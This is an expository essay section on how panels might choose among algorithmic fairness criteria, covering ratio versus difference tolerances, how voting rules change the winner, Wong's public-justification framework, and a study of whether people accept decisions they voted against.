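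A tolerance can be a difference or a ratio, as *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) explains, and the two can give opposite answers. The four-fifths rule in American employment discrimination law, described in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a panel adopted this rule and counted people left unflagged as selected. Under equalized odds, the tool leaves 60% of A and 72% of B unflagged, so it passes with a ratio of 83%. A 10-point limit on the difference would reject the same setting, because the gap is 12 points.

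No list of criteria and tolerances can guarantee that a system is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a system that satisfies every criterion on a finite list still violates some other criterion. This is true even when base rates are equal, whereas predictive parity and equalized odds conflict only when base rates differ. A panel can therefore say which violations it considers acceptable, but someone with a different criterion can always object.

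### How the voting rule changes the winner

*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) warns that different voting methods can produce different outcomes from the same rankings. Suppose that in a jury of 18, eight jurors rank predictive parity first, equalized odds second and demographic parity third. Six have the reverse ranking, and four put equalized odds first, demographic parity second and predictive parity third. Predictive parity wins if only first choices are counted. Demographic parity wins if the criterion with the fewest first choices is eliminated and those jurors' votes go to their second choice. Equalized odds wins if the criteria are compared in pairs, because a majority prefers it to each of the others.

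| Voting rule | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | Predictive parity | 8 votes, against 6 and 4 |
| Drop the option with the fewest first choices, then vote again | Demographic parity | 10 to 8 |
| Three points for a first choice, two for a second, one for a third | Equalized odds | 40 points, against 34 and 34 |
| Every option against every other | Equalized odds | 10 to 8 and 12 to 6 |
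| Unanimity | None | The panel must bargain or stop |

The preferences in the table are single-peaked along a shared line, but the winner still depends on the voting rule. Organisers should therefore fix the rule before anyone knows the rankings. A rule chosen afterwards would be hard to defend, because whoever chose it would also have chosen the winner.

 

Voting rules also differ in how they treat people who bear the errors, but a majority vote and a points vote can give the same result. Suppose 12 jurors belong to group B and six to group A, and each favors criteria that flag fewer harmless people in their own group. Predictive parity wins a majority vote 12 to 6, and harmless people in A keep their 40% chance of being flagged. It also wins a points vote that includes the compromise, with 42 points to 36 for the compromise and 30 for equalized odds.

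Unanimity gives both A's and B's jurors a veto. If the tool already satisfies predictive parity, B's jurors can keep that criterion by refusing every change. A veto therefore protects whichever group benefits from the existing setting. It can still help a small minority when everyone wants a decision, as in the second *EARN Fairness* team, which added consistency to its rule because one member wanted it. But it may also put more pressure on those who hold out.

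Organisers could instead require a majority among the jurors from each group, which would push both sides towards something like the compromise. The jury could still deadlock, so organisers would also have to announce in advance what happens if no option passes.

People can also judge specific cases instead of voting on named criteria. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) proposes showing people pairs of individuals and asking whether one should receive an outcome at least as good as the other's. Software then looks for the most accurate system consistent with the answers. This suits people who have a clear sense of unfair treatment but no view on equalized odds. When people disagree, though, somebody still has to decide whose answers count.

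### Wong's case for public justification

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Wong argues that choosing a fairness criterion is a political question before it is a technical one. Engineers can build a fair system only if they already know what fairness requires, and people reasonably disagree about that. Because the criteria conflict, any choice favours some people's interests over others'. Wong argues that in a democracy, people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it.

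Wong adapts a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for healthcare, where no budget can cover every reasonable claim. Since people cannot agree on the right outcome, the framework asks what would make a decision legitimate even to those who disagree with it. It sets four conditions:

- Publicity: decision-makers publish their choice and their reasons. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language who gains and who loses.
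- Relevance: the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms everyone can accept, would consider relevant.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge the decision, and decision-makers can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Regulation: a public body makes sure that the other three conditions are met, including by private companies.

Critics found "fair-minded" too vague, so Wong draws on the philosopher Gabriele Badano's stricter version of the second condition. In this version, decision-makers should look for the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Efficiency for society as a whole does not justify overriding the claims of the most vulnerable.

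In the worked example, the result of this test depends on which complaint is considered. Harmless people can object to their chance of being flagged. Equalized odds does best on this complaint, because the highest chance in either group is 20%, compared with 30% under the compromise and 40% under predictive parity. People who have been flagged can object to the chance that their flag is wrong. Predictive parity does best here, since that chance is at most 40% in either group, compared with 50% under the compromise and 57% under equalized odds. Wong accepts that the condition is not enough to settle competing claims. It still rules out some arguments and directs attention to the people with most to lose.

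Wong also thinks that counting votes is not enough. In one earlier proposal, researchers asked people online which facts about a person a system may fairly use, and designed the system around their votes. Wong objects that nobody had to give reasons or respond to anyone else's. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, likewise uses the democratic ideal of public reason to explain what justification people are owed for automated decisions. On this view, discussion has value even if it changes nobody's mind, because the losing side hears why it lost. But a panel that is still divided after discussion needs a voting rule, and Wong does not supply one.

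### Three objections

Affected groups may lose the vote even after a good exchange of reasons. Wong would reply that the majority must still justify its choice to them. This could help, since a majority that has to explain a 40% false positive rate in public may prefer a compromise. But it is weak protection if the majority is satisfied with its own explanation. Requiring a majority within each group and allowing appeals would protect a minority better.

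The law may also have settled part of the question. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that equalizing false positive rates with the least loss of safety generally requires different risk thresholds for different groups, and a law against treating people differently by race may forbid that. Wong replies that existing law is a useful but incomplete guide, because algorithms can disadvantage groups that no law protects and legislatures are slow to respond. Both points are right, so a panel should learn which options are lawful before it starts, and it can then choose among them or recommend a change in the law. A standard such as the four-fifths rule leaves the panel much to decide, because it doesn't cover error rates.

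Finally, a panel's choice may not be binding, so a court or company could ignore it and keep its old settings. Wong's fourth condition is meant to prevent this, but it requires a regulator with the power to enforce it. The EPA guidance offers a weaker safeguard: follow the panel's recommendations or explain why not. This is easier to enforce if the panel has named a criterion and a tolerance, rather than a vague goal such as "treat both groups fairly", because outsiders can then check the error rates.

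### Whether the losers accept the result

A legitimate procedure should lead at least some people to accept decisions they voted against. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested one way to encourage this in a randomized experiment with 181 online workers. The issues were a higher minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and preference for domestic over foreign workers. An AI interviewer recorded people's experiences of these issues. Some participants then explored a display that showed other people's positions and played clips of them describing their lives.

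Every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Even so, those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and felt they understood others better. They did not consistently become more curious about people who disagreed or more willing to engage with them, and seeing opposing views sometimes drew attention to divisions.

This is encouraging for a panel on fairness criteria, because the display could make a defeat more acceptable without changing anyone's preferred outcome. But the participants did not discuss the issues with one another, and losing a vote in an online study has no consequences, so a juror who loses a vote on a court's risk tool may care much more.

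The people with the most to lose, such as harmless defendants whom the tool flags, will usually not have been on the panel, so they will have heard none of the jurors' reasons and cast no vote. No known study has surveyed such defendants on whether a citizens' jury's choice of criterion would make the error easier to accept. For them, the right to appeal against a flag probably matters more than how well the jurors deliberated.
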